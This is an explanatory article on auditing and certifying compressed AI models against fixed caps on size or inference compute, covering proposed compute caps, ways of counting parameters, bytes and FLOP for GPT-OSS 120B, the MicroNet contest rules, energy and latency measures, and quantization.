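# Auditing and certifying compressed AI models against fixed limits on size or inference compute

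## Limits on model size and inference compute

Auditing a compressed AI model means checking whether a model that its developer has changed so that it is smaller or needs less compute to run stays within a stated, fixed limit. The limit may apply to the model's size, measured in learned parameters, stored bytes or memory, or to its inference compute, the arithmetic that a trained model performs when someone uses it. Certification adds a formal statement from a responsible body that the model complies.

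### What a model is and what it costs to run

Nearly all these models are neural networks. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes a neural network as a set of billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts step by step until the network scores well at its task. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights.

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. To produce one token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers, combines them with the parameters in layer after layer of multiplications and additions, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and begins another pass. Each parameter that takes part costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs roughly 2 × 10^11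 operations to write one. (Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token; these are the active parameters.)

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP) and its speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A limit of 10^20 FLOP caps the total amount of computation, but a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s does not, because a system running within that speed can do any amount of work given enough time.

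The developer uses training compute once, to produce the parameters, whereas every request uses inference compute. One request takes far less computation than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that requests to a widely used model can together take several orders of magnitude more than its training. The two are to some extent interchangeable. A user can put the same question to a model many times and keep the best answer, which gives some of the improvement that a larger training run would have given. This makes it awkward to limit training compute alone, and more so as inference grows. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work on multi-step tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall.

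Developers can compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits (quantization), removing some of them (pruning), or training a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). Each method can reduce the compute needed to produce an answer, often with little loss of quality, so each changes what a fixed limit permits.

### Caps, thresholds and where limits come from

A cap is a limit that nobody may exceed. A developer may cross a threshold, but must then report, run tests or admit inspectors. Measurement errors matter more under a cap, because a developer who undercounts by half can get a forbidden model through, rather than just avoiding some reporting and scrutiny. These terms are used loosely in the literature, and some of the "thresholds" discussed below are caps.

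The oldest limit on model size is the memory of the device. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which is too much for one chip. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 35 gigabytes, which fits and leaves room for working data. Nobody has to enforce this limit, because a model that is too big either fails to load or spills into slower memory and runs very slowly. A second kind of limit is set by contest organizers, whose rules cap the size of the models that entrants submit.

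Lawmakers have so far used training compute as a threshold that triggers extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and its provider then has to assess risks and report incidents. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required reporting at the same threshold until President Trump revoked it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends this use of compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". As of December 5, 2026, no law in force appears to cap the size or inference compute of deployed general-purpose models. The prominent AI statutes contain no such cap, though a procurement rule in some jurisdiction may.

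Binding caps exist as proposals. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have banned the development of any AI system above an agreed amount of computation. By late 2026 there was much more debate about binding limits, but most of it concerned other quantities. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a given level of capability arrive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), these include a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later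 training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea and describes three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. None of these would cap the size of a deployed model or the amount of computation it may use.

### Aguirre's two caps

The clearest numerical proposal that covers inference comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his *Keep the Future Human*, calls on governments to impose two hard limits, both adjustable later: 10^27 FLOP for the total computation behind any model output, and 10^20 FLOP/s for the rate of computation. Reporting duties would begin at 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

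These are limits for data centres. The chapter equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about a thousand H100s doing inference, so the rate cap equals around 100,000 H100s. A cluster running at that rate would take 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, to perform 10^27 operations. With the 100-billion-parameter model above, it could generate about 500 million tokens per second.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define what counts towards each limit. They start from a "compute causal graph", which contains all the computations that could have changed a given output if their results had been different. The graph includes the model's own run, its training and the preparation of its data. If another AI model produced some of that data, the graph also includes that model's computations, and so on back to a point where a human made a significant change to the input. The *Appendixes* use this graph to define three quantities.

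- Training Compute is everything in the graph of the network itself, fine-tuning included.
- Output Compute is everything in the graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

The *Appendixes* specify that, under the first definition, a distilled model's training includes that of the larger model it learned from as well as its own. By the same logic, a pruned or quantized model's training includes all of the original model's training. A developer therefore cannot get a model under the 10^27 cap by compressing it. Compression does help with the rate cap, because a compressed model needs fewer operations per token.

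The definitions are ambiguous in ways an auditor would have to resolve. The chapter applies the 10^27 FLOP limit to everything behind an output, while the worked example in the *Appendixes* applies it only to training. If a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP runs as an agent whose every step builds on the last, the chapter's definition leaves it 10^26 FLOP, which it would use up in under twelve days at the maximum rate. Under the example's reading, it can run indefinitely. The rate is also ambiguous. The *Appendixes* approximate it by the speed of the whole cluster that performs the inference, which makes sense if all the cluster's outputs count as a single series. If each user's conversation is a separate series, the same cluster is far below the cap.

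Aguirre proposes two caps on computation, one to keep AI from becoming too powerful and one to keep it from operating too fast. He calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy for capability, but inspectors can measure it, and it depends on scarce hardware from a handful of companies. Governments could therefore enforce the caps through the chip supply chain, partly with controls built into the chips, without having to judge what software can do.

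The main objection is that a fixed number of operations yields more capability every year. Aguirre's notes cite a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold annually, and he accepts that if the most capable systems improved at such a rate, a computation limit would not stay useful for long. More recent estimates are higher. The older standard figure for language models is about threefold a year, but MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), using models from 2023 to 2025, estimates that the computation needed to match an existing model's capability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. If a capability requires 10^27 FLOP on the day a cap comes into force, a year later it would require about 3 × 10^26 at the older rate, and between 2 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 at the newer ones.

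Anthropic's figures from December 2026 also support this objection. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted the company's disclosure that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including later stages of training. A cap of 10^27 would not have restricted any of those models. Another user replied that the very largest models may have used more, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. The figures are also hard to compare with Aguirre's, which would include the training of any larger model that supplied data, because developers usually leave that out. Still, the objection seems basically right about any cap that stays fixed. Aguirre's answer is that an international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, which is reasonable but replaces a clear limit with a recurring negotiation.

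The rate cap also becomes less restrictive over time in the same way, and compression causes much of this change. If a developer halves the operations per token without reducing quality, the same 10^20 FLOP/s yields twice the output.

### A draft treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty, initially for the United States and China. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure and less than some near-frontier models of 2025 had used. It would also cap further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP and require advance approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22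 FLOP. The draft calls all three levels thresholds, but the first two are caps. As precedent, the paper cites the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

MIRI's staff would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take either, so they chose a low limit. They also take the objection about better algorithms more seriously than Aguirre does, and to address it, the treaty would restrict research into more efficient training as well.

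The draft does not cap inference. Scher and colleagues argue that inference needs no controls if nobody trains a dangerous model, and that such controls "would require more invasive measures". They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Part of that difficulty is finding out what the inference is for. An inspector who enforces a numerical ceiling needs to know only how much inference takes place, which is easier to establish but still difficult.

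The treaty would still affect some compressed models, because it defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters by learning or search. Rounding an old model's parameters to fewer bits would presumably not count, but retraining the model afterwards to recover lost performance would, and so would distillation.

The draft's hardware rule also sets an indirect size threshold. Any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model that needs more than this cannot run entirely in chip memory outside a monitored site. Before any allowance for working data, the threshold is 640 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter and 2.56 trillion at 4 bits. Quantization alone would therefore move many large models below the threshold. The draft's rule for counting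 operations gives no discount for low-precision arithmetic, but the draft has no equivalent rule for memory.

### Three claims to confirm

If a regulator set a size limit of 40 gigabytes and a company submitted a compressed model of 35 gigabytes, the regulator might ask an auditor to confirm any of three things.

1. The file is within the limit. The auditor has the file and can count, provided that it is complete and does not rely on further files or data elsewhere.
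2. The file is the one that the company actually runs for its customers. Nothing in the file can establish this. The company could hand over the 35-gigabyte model and answer requests with the 140-gigabyte original, which would probably give better answers.
3. The use of the model stays within the limit. A small model can consume enormous amounts of inference compute if the operator runs it a thousand times per question or lets it work for a week.

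Each claim can be true while the others are false, and different limits require different claims. For a limit set by a phone's memory, the first claim is nearly enough. A legal size limit on a commercial service requires the first and second. Aguirre's rate cap depends almost entirely on the third, and his cap on total computation also requires records of the model's training and ancestry, which the auditor cannot reconstruct from the parameters. Keep the Future Human would let companies begin with good-faith quarterly estimates of their computation and only later require cryptographically attested totals with each output. Scher and colleagues, who assume that the parties distrust each other, propose on-site inspectors, declarations of what the chips are running, and re-running declared workloads to check the declarations.

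## Counting a model's size and inference compute

Someone has to define what a limit counts before an auditor can confirm that a model is within it. Engineers measure a model's size in at least five ways and its inference compute in at least four, and the same model can be well within a limit by one measure and far over it by another.

Most of the examples below use GPT-OSS 120B, a language model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download. It is no longer a leading model, but OpenAI published the dimensions needed for the arithmetic, and MLCommons, the consortium that runs the MLPerf speed benchmarks, uses it as a test model.

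### Five measures of size

- **Total parameters:** every learned number in the model.
- **Active parameters:** those that take part in processing one token.
- **Stored bytes:** the space that the parameters occupy on disk, in the format the developer ships.
- **Complete artifact:** the stored parameters plus everything else that the model needs to run, including code and data.
- **Peak memory:** the most memory in use at any moment while the model runs.

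OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.83 billion total parameters and 5.13 billion active ones for gpt-oss-120b. The two counts differ because the model is a mixture of experts. Each of its 36 layers contains 128 blocks of parameters called experts, and a small component called the router selects four of them for every token. The experts hold about 114.7 billion parameters, so one token uses 4/128 of that, or 3.58 billion. It also uses all 0.96 billion parameters of the attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones, and the 0.58 billion in the matrix that scores possible next tokens. The sum is 5.12 billion, which matches OpenAI's figure to within rounding.

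This count also depends on which parameters are included. OpenAI sensibly leaves out the table that turns each incoming token into numbers, since the model only looks up one row of it per token. Including the table's 0.58 billion parameters would give 5.7 billion. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the source of most of today's counting formulas, left out both the table and the scoring matrix, which here would give 4.5 billion. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), this convention produces a large, systematic error in operation counts for smaller models, where the vocabulary makes up more of the total.

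Active parameters are a poor measure of size. A limit of six billion active parameters would admit GPT-OSS 120B but exclude Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which uses all eight billion of its parameters for every token, even though the GPT-OSS file is four times as large. Vendors' labels can be an even poorer guide. The inventory of 86 downloadable models in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) lists Google's Gemma 4 E2B with five billion parameters, of which two billion are "effective", and the product's name includes only the smaller number.

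### From parameters to bytes

The size of a complete artifact is a sum:

stored bits = sum over all tensors of (number of values × bits per value) + scales + sparse indices + tokenizer + code + external data

A tensor is a block of numbers, such as one weight matrix. Quantization typically stores a group of weights as low-precision numbers with one shared multiplier, called the scale. Sparse indices record which positions still hold a weight after pruning.

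At 16 bits per value, 117 billion parameters take up 117 × 10^9 × 16 / 8 bytes, or 234 GB. At 4 bits they take up 58.5 GB. If every 32 weights share one 8-bit scale, each weight takes up another quarter of a bit, and the total at 4.25 bits is about 62 GB.

The published file is a little larger, at 60.8 GiB (65.3 GB, since a GiB is 2^30 bytes). It is larger because OpenAI quantized only the experts. These take 60.9 GB at 4.25 bits per parameter. If the remaining 2.1 billion parameters take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB, for a total of 65.1 GB, which is close to the published size. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists another version of the same model, in a format popular on personal computers, at 63,387,346,208 bytes. Whoever converted it presumably stored some of the non-expert parameters with fewer bits.

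A limit of "64 gigabytes" would therefore be ambiguous, because a gigabyte can mean 10^9 bytes or 2^30 bytes, which is 7 percent more. The smaller file passes under both definitions, but OpenAI's own file passes only under the second.

An auditor has to add up the sizes of a model's tensors, because the advertised precision is also an unreliable guide to the model's size. In Yang and Armour's inventory, the 8-bit version of Qwen3 235B is half the size of the 16-bit version, as expected, but the 8-bit version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B is only a third smaller, at 4.9 GiB against 7.4 GiB.

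The remaining terms matter more for small models. GPT-OSS's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, has 201,088 entries. It takes up a few megabytes, which is negligible beside 62 GB but a significant share of a 16 MB contest limit. External data is the term most open to abuse. A developer can shrink a model's parameters and let the program look facts up in a 500 GB database, which makes the model seem small if the database isn't counted.

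### Memory in use

A file can be within its limit and still need far more memory than its size suggests. As a language model works, it keeps intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid computing them again for each new one. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of this store, the KV cache, as

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per value

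where a head is one of several parallel parts of the attention mechanism, and the 2 is there because the model keeps two lists of numbers per head, "keys" and "values". For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, this comes to 327,680 bytes per token. A text of 128,000 tokens adds 42 GB to the 140 GB of parameters.

GPT-OSS 120B needs much less, because half of its layers attend to only the last 128 tokens. The other 18 layers have 8 key-value heads of dimension 64, so at 16 bits their cache takes 36,864 bytes per token, or 4.8 GB at the maximum length of 131,072 tokens. But each user needs a separate cache, so a hundred simultaneous users with full-length texts would need about 480 GB, more than seven times the size of the model file. A limit on peak memory is therefore of little use unless it also specifies the text length and the number of simultaneous users.

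A memory limit does not restrict the size of the file either. In *Memory-Sovereign Inference*, Stepanek (2026) ran a model with 45 GiB of parameters on a machine with a 24 GiB graphics card and a hard limit of 11 GiB on main memory, by reading parts of the model from storage as needed. Over a 32,000-token prompt, the model used all of its experts, at least 43.6 GiB in total, so the small number of active parameters per token does not explain how it ran within these limits. The 64 tokens it then produced, and all the scores used to choose them, were identical to those of a reference run.

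Stepanek also notes that the usual figure for a running program's memory omits file contents that the operating system caches for it, so an auditor may see low memory use while the machine holds much of the model in memory. To count this memory too, Stepanek had the operating system enforce the limit on the combined memory of the program, its helper processes and those cached files.

Swapping parameters in and out is slow. When Yang and Armour moved 57 percent of one model's parameters and 91 percent of another's to slower memory, the runs took 7 to 19 times as long as predicted by the trend for models that fit in faster memory. That is probably too slow for a chat service, but it may be acceptable to somebody who can wait overnight for an answer.

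### Operations per token

The figure of two operations per parameter comes from matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. Every output is a weighted sum of inputs, and a sum over n weights takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or near enough 2n operations. This gives the standard approximation:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

For GPT-OSS 120B, that is 2 × 5.1 billion, or about 10.2 billion FLOP per token. Quantization does not change this number, because a 4-bit weight still takes part in one multiplication and one addition.

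The literature does not apply the formula consistently. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) notes that some authors count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which would give 5.1 billion. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes six operations per parameter for the same pass, which would give 30.6 billion. The six appears to be a mistake, because Kaplan and colleagues derived that figure for training, which adds a backward pass that works out corrections and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Even so, published conventions differ by a factor of six for the same token and model, and a developer close to a limit has an incentive to use the one that gives the lowest count.

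The formula also assumes that the model uses each active parameter once per token, but some designs reuse parameters. A network that applies one layer ten times does as much arithmetic as an ordinary ten-layer network but stores a tenth of the parameters. *The Framework Tax* (2023) lists this reuse, called weight tying, among the reasons why parameter counts are misleading. For such a model, an auditor has to count each parameter every time the model uses it.

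### Operations per answer

Attention adds a cost that grows with the length of the text, because each new token is compared with all the earlier ones. By Singh's formula, every earlier token costs 4 operations per head for each unit of head dimension. GPT-OSS 120B has 64 such heads of dimension 64 per layer, and 18 layers that look back over the whole text, so each earlier token adds about 295,000 operations. After 5,000 tokens, attention adds 15 percent to the cost of a new token. After about 34,000 it costs as much as all the parameters together. (Kaplan and colleagues' formula has a 2 where Singh's has a 4. The two agree if theirs is an average over a whole text, since a token halfway through looks back over only half of it.)

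The prompt costs something too. Every input token passes through the same layers as an output token, and the hardware merely handles many of them at once. In the speed test that MLCommons built around GPT-OSS 120B, which consists of summarizing medical articles, the mean input is 5,000 tokens and the mean output 1,250. In its accuracy test, on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, the model may write up to 32,768 tokens. Counting only the parameters used for output tokens, a maximum-length answer takes 26 times as much computation as an average summary, with exactly the same file. Adding attention and assuming a 5,000-token prompt in both cases gives the following, in units of 10^12 FLOP:

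| Part of the work | 1,250 output tokens | 32,768 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, parameters | 51 | 51 |
| Prompt, attention | 4 | 4 |
| Output, parameters | 13 | 334 |
| Output, attention | 2 | 208 |
| Total | 70 | 597 |

The ratio is now 8.6. When the model gives the short answer, nearly four fifths of the computation goes into processing the input, which a limit that counts only output tokens would miss. The simple formula leaves out the computation for attention when the model gives the long answer.

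Models often give better answers when they write more first. OpenAI trained the model with three levels of reasoning effort, which differ in how much it writes before it answers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 50.4 percent at the low level and 92.5 percent at the high level. A limit on size would not affect this difference, because the model is the same size at every level.

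An exact compute count should list what it leaves out. *LEAP-LLM* (2026), which applies language models to heart recordings, has separate formulas for reading the input and writing the output. It counts the scoring matrix only once for the whole prompt, because the model does not need to predict the prompt's tokens. For GPT-OSS 120B, this would lower the compute counted for the prompt by about a tenth. The formulas also leave out minor steps such as normalization, and the whole encoder that converts the recording into a form the language model can read. Leaving out the encoder is reasonable when comparing the compute of language models, but in a legal limit it would encourage developers to move work into the encoder.

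Repeated sampling multiplies the number of output tokens. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), one configuration of an experiment on long chains of tool calls sampled GPT-OSS 120B three times on each sub-question and took the majority answer. Three samples of the short answer above would take three times as much compute as one if the server processed the prompt each time, but only 1.4 times as much if it processed the prompt once and kept the cache. Servers commonly keep the cache, so a limit must specify whether it counts the tokens a user sends or those the hardware processes.

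Draft models cause the strangest disagreement. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps them up to the first one it rejects. The output has the same statistical distribution as the large model's own. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, work out how the number of operations changes. If the small model makes g guesses, the large model accepts each with probability a, and the small model needs a fraction c of the large one's operations per token, the number of operations grows by the factor

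(1 − a)(gc + g + 1) / (1 − a^(g+1))

By Leviathan and colleagues' count, speculative decoding with five guesses per check, an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a draft model that uses negligible compute does 63 percent more arithmetic than ordinary decoding and produces text up to 3.69 times as fast. *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (2026) counts only one token's worth of the large model's operations per check, however many guesses it checks. By that rule, the same procedure uses 73 percent fewer operations than ordinary decoding. A regulator should use Leviathan and colleagues' count, because the large model has to process every guess through every layer. The draft model also belongs in the artifact, and its bytes count towards any size limit.

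### Operations per second and per deployment

A limit in FLOP/s can refer either to the chips' rated capacity or to the operations they actually perform. When a server generates text for a single user, it spends nearly all its time fetching parameters from memory. Singh calculates that an H100 then runs at 1/295 of its full arithmetic rate, so the two readings of a limit can differ by a factor of several hundred. Aguirre converts 10^18 FLOP/s into about a thousand H100s, which treats the rate as capacity. Capacity is easier to inspect.

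The total compute for a deployment is the sum over all requests in a stated period. A million of the short answers above per day would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP, an average of 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is slightly less than the rated 16-bit speed of one H100. A million of the long ones would take nearly nine times as much. The sum is well defined when a company runs its own model, but no one can compute it for a model that anybody can download, because the copies run on machines the developer never sees.

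### The MicroNet rules

The most thorough public attempt to put size and operations into one set of rules was a contest. The MicroNet Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, asked for the smallest and cheapest model that still reached a fixed quality, for example 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. An entry's score was the sum of two ratios, its storage and its operations, each relative to a published baseline model. Lower was better. The organizers' worked example for ImageNet has 3 million parameters against the baseline's 6.9 million, and 500 million operations against 1,170 million:

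3 / 6.9 + 500 / 1,170 = 0.862

A 32-bit parameter counted as one parameter, and an 8-bit parameter as a quarter of one. Operations were counted by the width of their wider input, so multiplying a 3-bit number by a 5-bit number counted as 5/32 of an operation, and multiplying an 8-bit number by a 32-bit number counted as a whole one. Entrants who did no quantization could count their parameters and multiplications as 16-bit, though additions still counted as 32-bit. Entrants who used fewer than 16 bits anywhere lost this allowance. If the figures in the worked example were raw 32-bit counts, with additions making up half the operations, the allowance would lower the score to 0.54. Actually quantizing both weights and inputs to 4 bits would lower it to about 0.29, before counting the scales.

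The rules counted the indices of a pruned model's remaining weights toward its size. They assumed that an entrant stores those weights plus a bitmask, which uses one bit per position to show where they belong. Pruning half of a 4-bit matrix therefore saves 25 percent of its storage rather than 50, since each position takes an average of 2 bits for weights and 1 bit for the mask. Pruning in blocks requires a smaller mask. A 512 × 128 matrix pruned in 4 × 4 blocks needs a mask of 4,096 bits instead of 65,536.

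These rules are precise and mostly sensible, but they count theoretical operations, which may differ from those the hardware performs. Entrants could simulate low precision by running ordinary 32-bit operations on rounded numbers and still claim the fractional count. Multiplications by pruned weights also didn't count, even if the hardware performed them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count every operation the hardware performs, including multiplications by zero. They write about training, but the same principle applies to inference.

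Fractional counting also works poorly when weights and inputs have different bit widths. This matters more now than in 2019, because large language models often have 4-bit weights and 16-bit inputs. Under the wider-input rule, each multiplication in such a model counts as half an operation, the same as in a 16-bit model. But whether the inputs stay at 16 bits can depend on the chip, so an auditor who has only the model file cannot settle the count. Yang and Armour ran models in one 4-bit format using native 4-bit routines on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and routines that keep 16-bit inputs on older chips.

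The score's largest omission is peak activation memory, which the organizers acknowledged. Activations are the intermediate values that pass between layers, and according to the rules, they can take up more space than the parameters. The organizers left them out because the exact peak is hard to calculate for a network with many branches, and they wanted simple rules for a first contest. The score also has no term for program code, time or energy.

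### Latency and energy

Latency, the time a user waits, and energy use can be measured directly, without deciding how to count a multiplication. But they are different quantities from the operation count, and can rank the same models differently. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared ordinary language models with one kind that reuses its layers and another that has many experts, and found that their ranking reversed depending on the measure used. It warned that developers can make a model look efficient by reporting only the favourable measure.

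Memory traffic is the main reason. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on a recent Nvidia chip in which reading one byte from memory takes about 93 picojoules and one 16-bit operation takes about 0.5. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes about 190 times as much energy as using it once. If the server handles many requests together, it reads the weight once for all of them, and the energy per token falls. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) therefore counts arithmetic and memory operations separately for every step.

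This explains why draft models can save energy even though they add arithmetic. For single requests, Ma and colleagues found that the best drafting scheme for each of 11 models cut the energy of text generation by a median of 54 percent. The saving usually shrank as the server handled more requests together. For Qwen3 14B, it fell from 54 percent with one request to 18 percent with 64. In large batches, some drafting schemes used more energy than generating text without drafting.

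Latency depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an earlier experiment on layers of image-recognition networks and confirmed that layers with equal operation counts take different times. On their newer chip, the times also jumped and oscillated as the layers grew, and a correction formula from the original study generally underestimated them. A more serious problem with a latency limit is that an operator can meet it by buying more hardware. For example, MLPerf's interactive test requires GPT-OSS 120B to start its answer within 2 seconds and then produce a token every 15 milliseconds, but those figures don't restrict how many chips share the work.

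Energy is the better substitute, though an imperfect one. Yang and Armour measured the energy use of 134 configurations of their 86 models. Ranking models by the number of tokens they generate put 18 to 24 percent of pairs in the wrong order of energy use, and active parameters were an even worse predictor. Two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights cut energy use by about 27 percent without changing the operation count. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a study of small models that analyse program code, found a correlation between operations and energy on one task and none on another. It attributes the mismatch to the counting formula, which gives an upper bound far above the number of operations that simple inputs require.

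On the other hand, Yang and Armour's energy rankings were almost identical across four kinds of hardware, which is encouraging for reproducible testing. The absolute figures were less stable. On one server, handling a single request at a time took on average 6.6 times as much energy per token as running at full load. The figures also depended on which components the meter covered. One small Nvidia desktop used 39 percent less energy than a large graphics card when the meter covered only the desktop's graphics processor, but 3 percent more when it covered the whole chip package with its memory.

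### Which wording suits which purpose

The US government has chosen the wrong formula for measuring computer performance before. For years, its export controls relied on "composite theoretical performance", which gave credit for operations on short numbers, even though those were not the operations that mattered for security. By 2006, cheap, mass-produced machines scored as high as specialized supercomputers, and the government replaced the measure (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

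For AI models, the choice depends on what the limit is for:

| Purpose | Measure | What the wording must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the model on a given device | Peak memory | Text length, number of users, whether parameters may stay in storage |
| Keep the model small to store or send | Bytes of the complete artifact | Decimal or binary units, which files and data count |
| Restrict the effort behind one answer | FLOP per answer | Prompt, attention, repeated samples, draft models |
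| Restrict a provider's total activity | FLOP per second or per month | Rated or executed operations, averaging period |
| Restrict power use | Measured energy | Position of the meter, load on the server |
| Guarantee quick replies | Latency | Percentile, length of prompt and answer |

The table leaves out total parameters, but a cap on them would be useful if a regulator wants to restrict what models can do and quantized models keep most of their ability. Developers can't get under such a cap by quantizing, since the 234 GB and 62 GB versions of GPT-OSS 120B have the same parameter count. However, parameter count doesn't measure anything that happens when the model runs.

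Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators set separate thresholds for money and computation, so that developers can't evade them by trading one for the other. The same reasoning favours separate limits on size and inference compute over a combined score like MicroNet's, in which a very small file can offset a lot of arithmetic. Casper and colleagues also want itemized reports, so that an inspector can see what a developer left out.

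A cap on inference compute might then read: "no more than 10^15 FLOP per answer, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations at any precision, and including every sample and every token that the hardware reads, writes, drafts or discards." Under that rule, GPT-OSS 120B could write one answer of 32,768 tokens to a 5,000-token prompt, which takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP. Generating two answers of that length and keeping the better one would exceed the cap.

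## How a model is compressed to fit a limit

Each compression method affects file size, memory and arithmetic differently, so compressing a model to meet one limit may bring it no closer to meeting another.

### Rounding weights to a few bits

Trained weights usually take 16 bits each. Quantization replaces each weight with a small integer, its code, in five steps:

1. Divide the weights into blocks, typically of 32 to 128.
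2. Choose a scale for each block, for example its largest absolute value divided by the largest code.
3. Divide each weight by the scale and round the result to the nearest integer.
4. Store the codes and the scale, and discard the original weights.
5. When the model runs, multiply each code by the scale to reconstruct an approximate weight.

For example, a block of four weights, 0.12, −0.53, 0.90 and −0.07, can be represented with codes from −7 to 7, which fit in four bits. The scale is the largest weight divided by the largest code, 0.90/7, or about 0.1286.

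| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Code | Reconstructed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.129 | +0.009 |
| −0.53 | −4.12 | −4 | −0.514 | +0.016 |
| 0.90 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.900 | 0 |
| −0.07 | −0.54 | −1 | −0.129 | −0.059 |

No error can exceed half the scale, 0.064. That is little compared with 0.90, but it is enough to nearly double the smallest weight.

The largest weight in a block determines how coarse the rounding is for all the others. If the 0.90 were 3.60, the scale would be four times as large, and both 0.12 and −0.07 would round to zero. Smaller blocks confine this damage but need more scales. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, give the cost as n + m/B bits per weight, for n-bit codes, m-bit scales and blocks of B weights. With 4-bit codes and 16-bit scales, that is 4.5 bits in blocks of 32 and 4.125 in blocks of 128. (The block of four above would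 need 8 bits per weight, which is why nobody uses such small blocks.)

Plain rounding works down to about 4 bits per weight and then fails abruptly. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Pythia, a family of small research models, in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*. With one scale for each row of a weight matrix, prediction error rose a lot at 3 bits but little at 4 or more. Using a separate scale for each smaller block of weights helped at 3 bits but made almost no difference at 4 and 5.

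Developers also store the most sensitive parts at higher precision. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), Kimi K2 Thinking stores most of its experts in 4 bits but keeps its attention, router, embeddings and output matrix in 16 bits. DeepSeek's 4-bit release stores most of the parameters outside its experts in 8 bits.

### Calibration data and GPTQ

Rounding each weight to the nearest code keeps the weights as accurate as possible, but the accuracy of the layer's output matters more. If an input is nearly always close to zero, errors in the weights that multiply it have little effect on the output. To find out which errors matter, developers run a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and record the inputs X that reach each layer. They then look for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the output error ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W is the layer's original weights.

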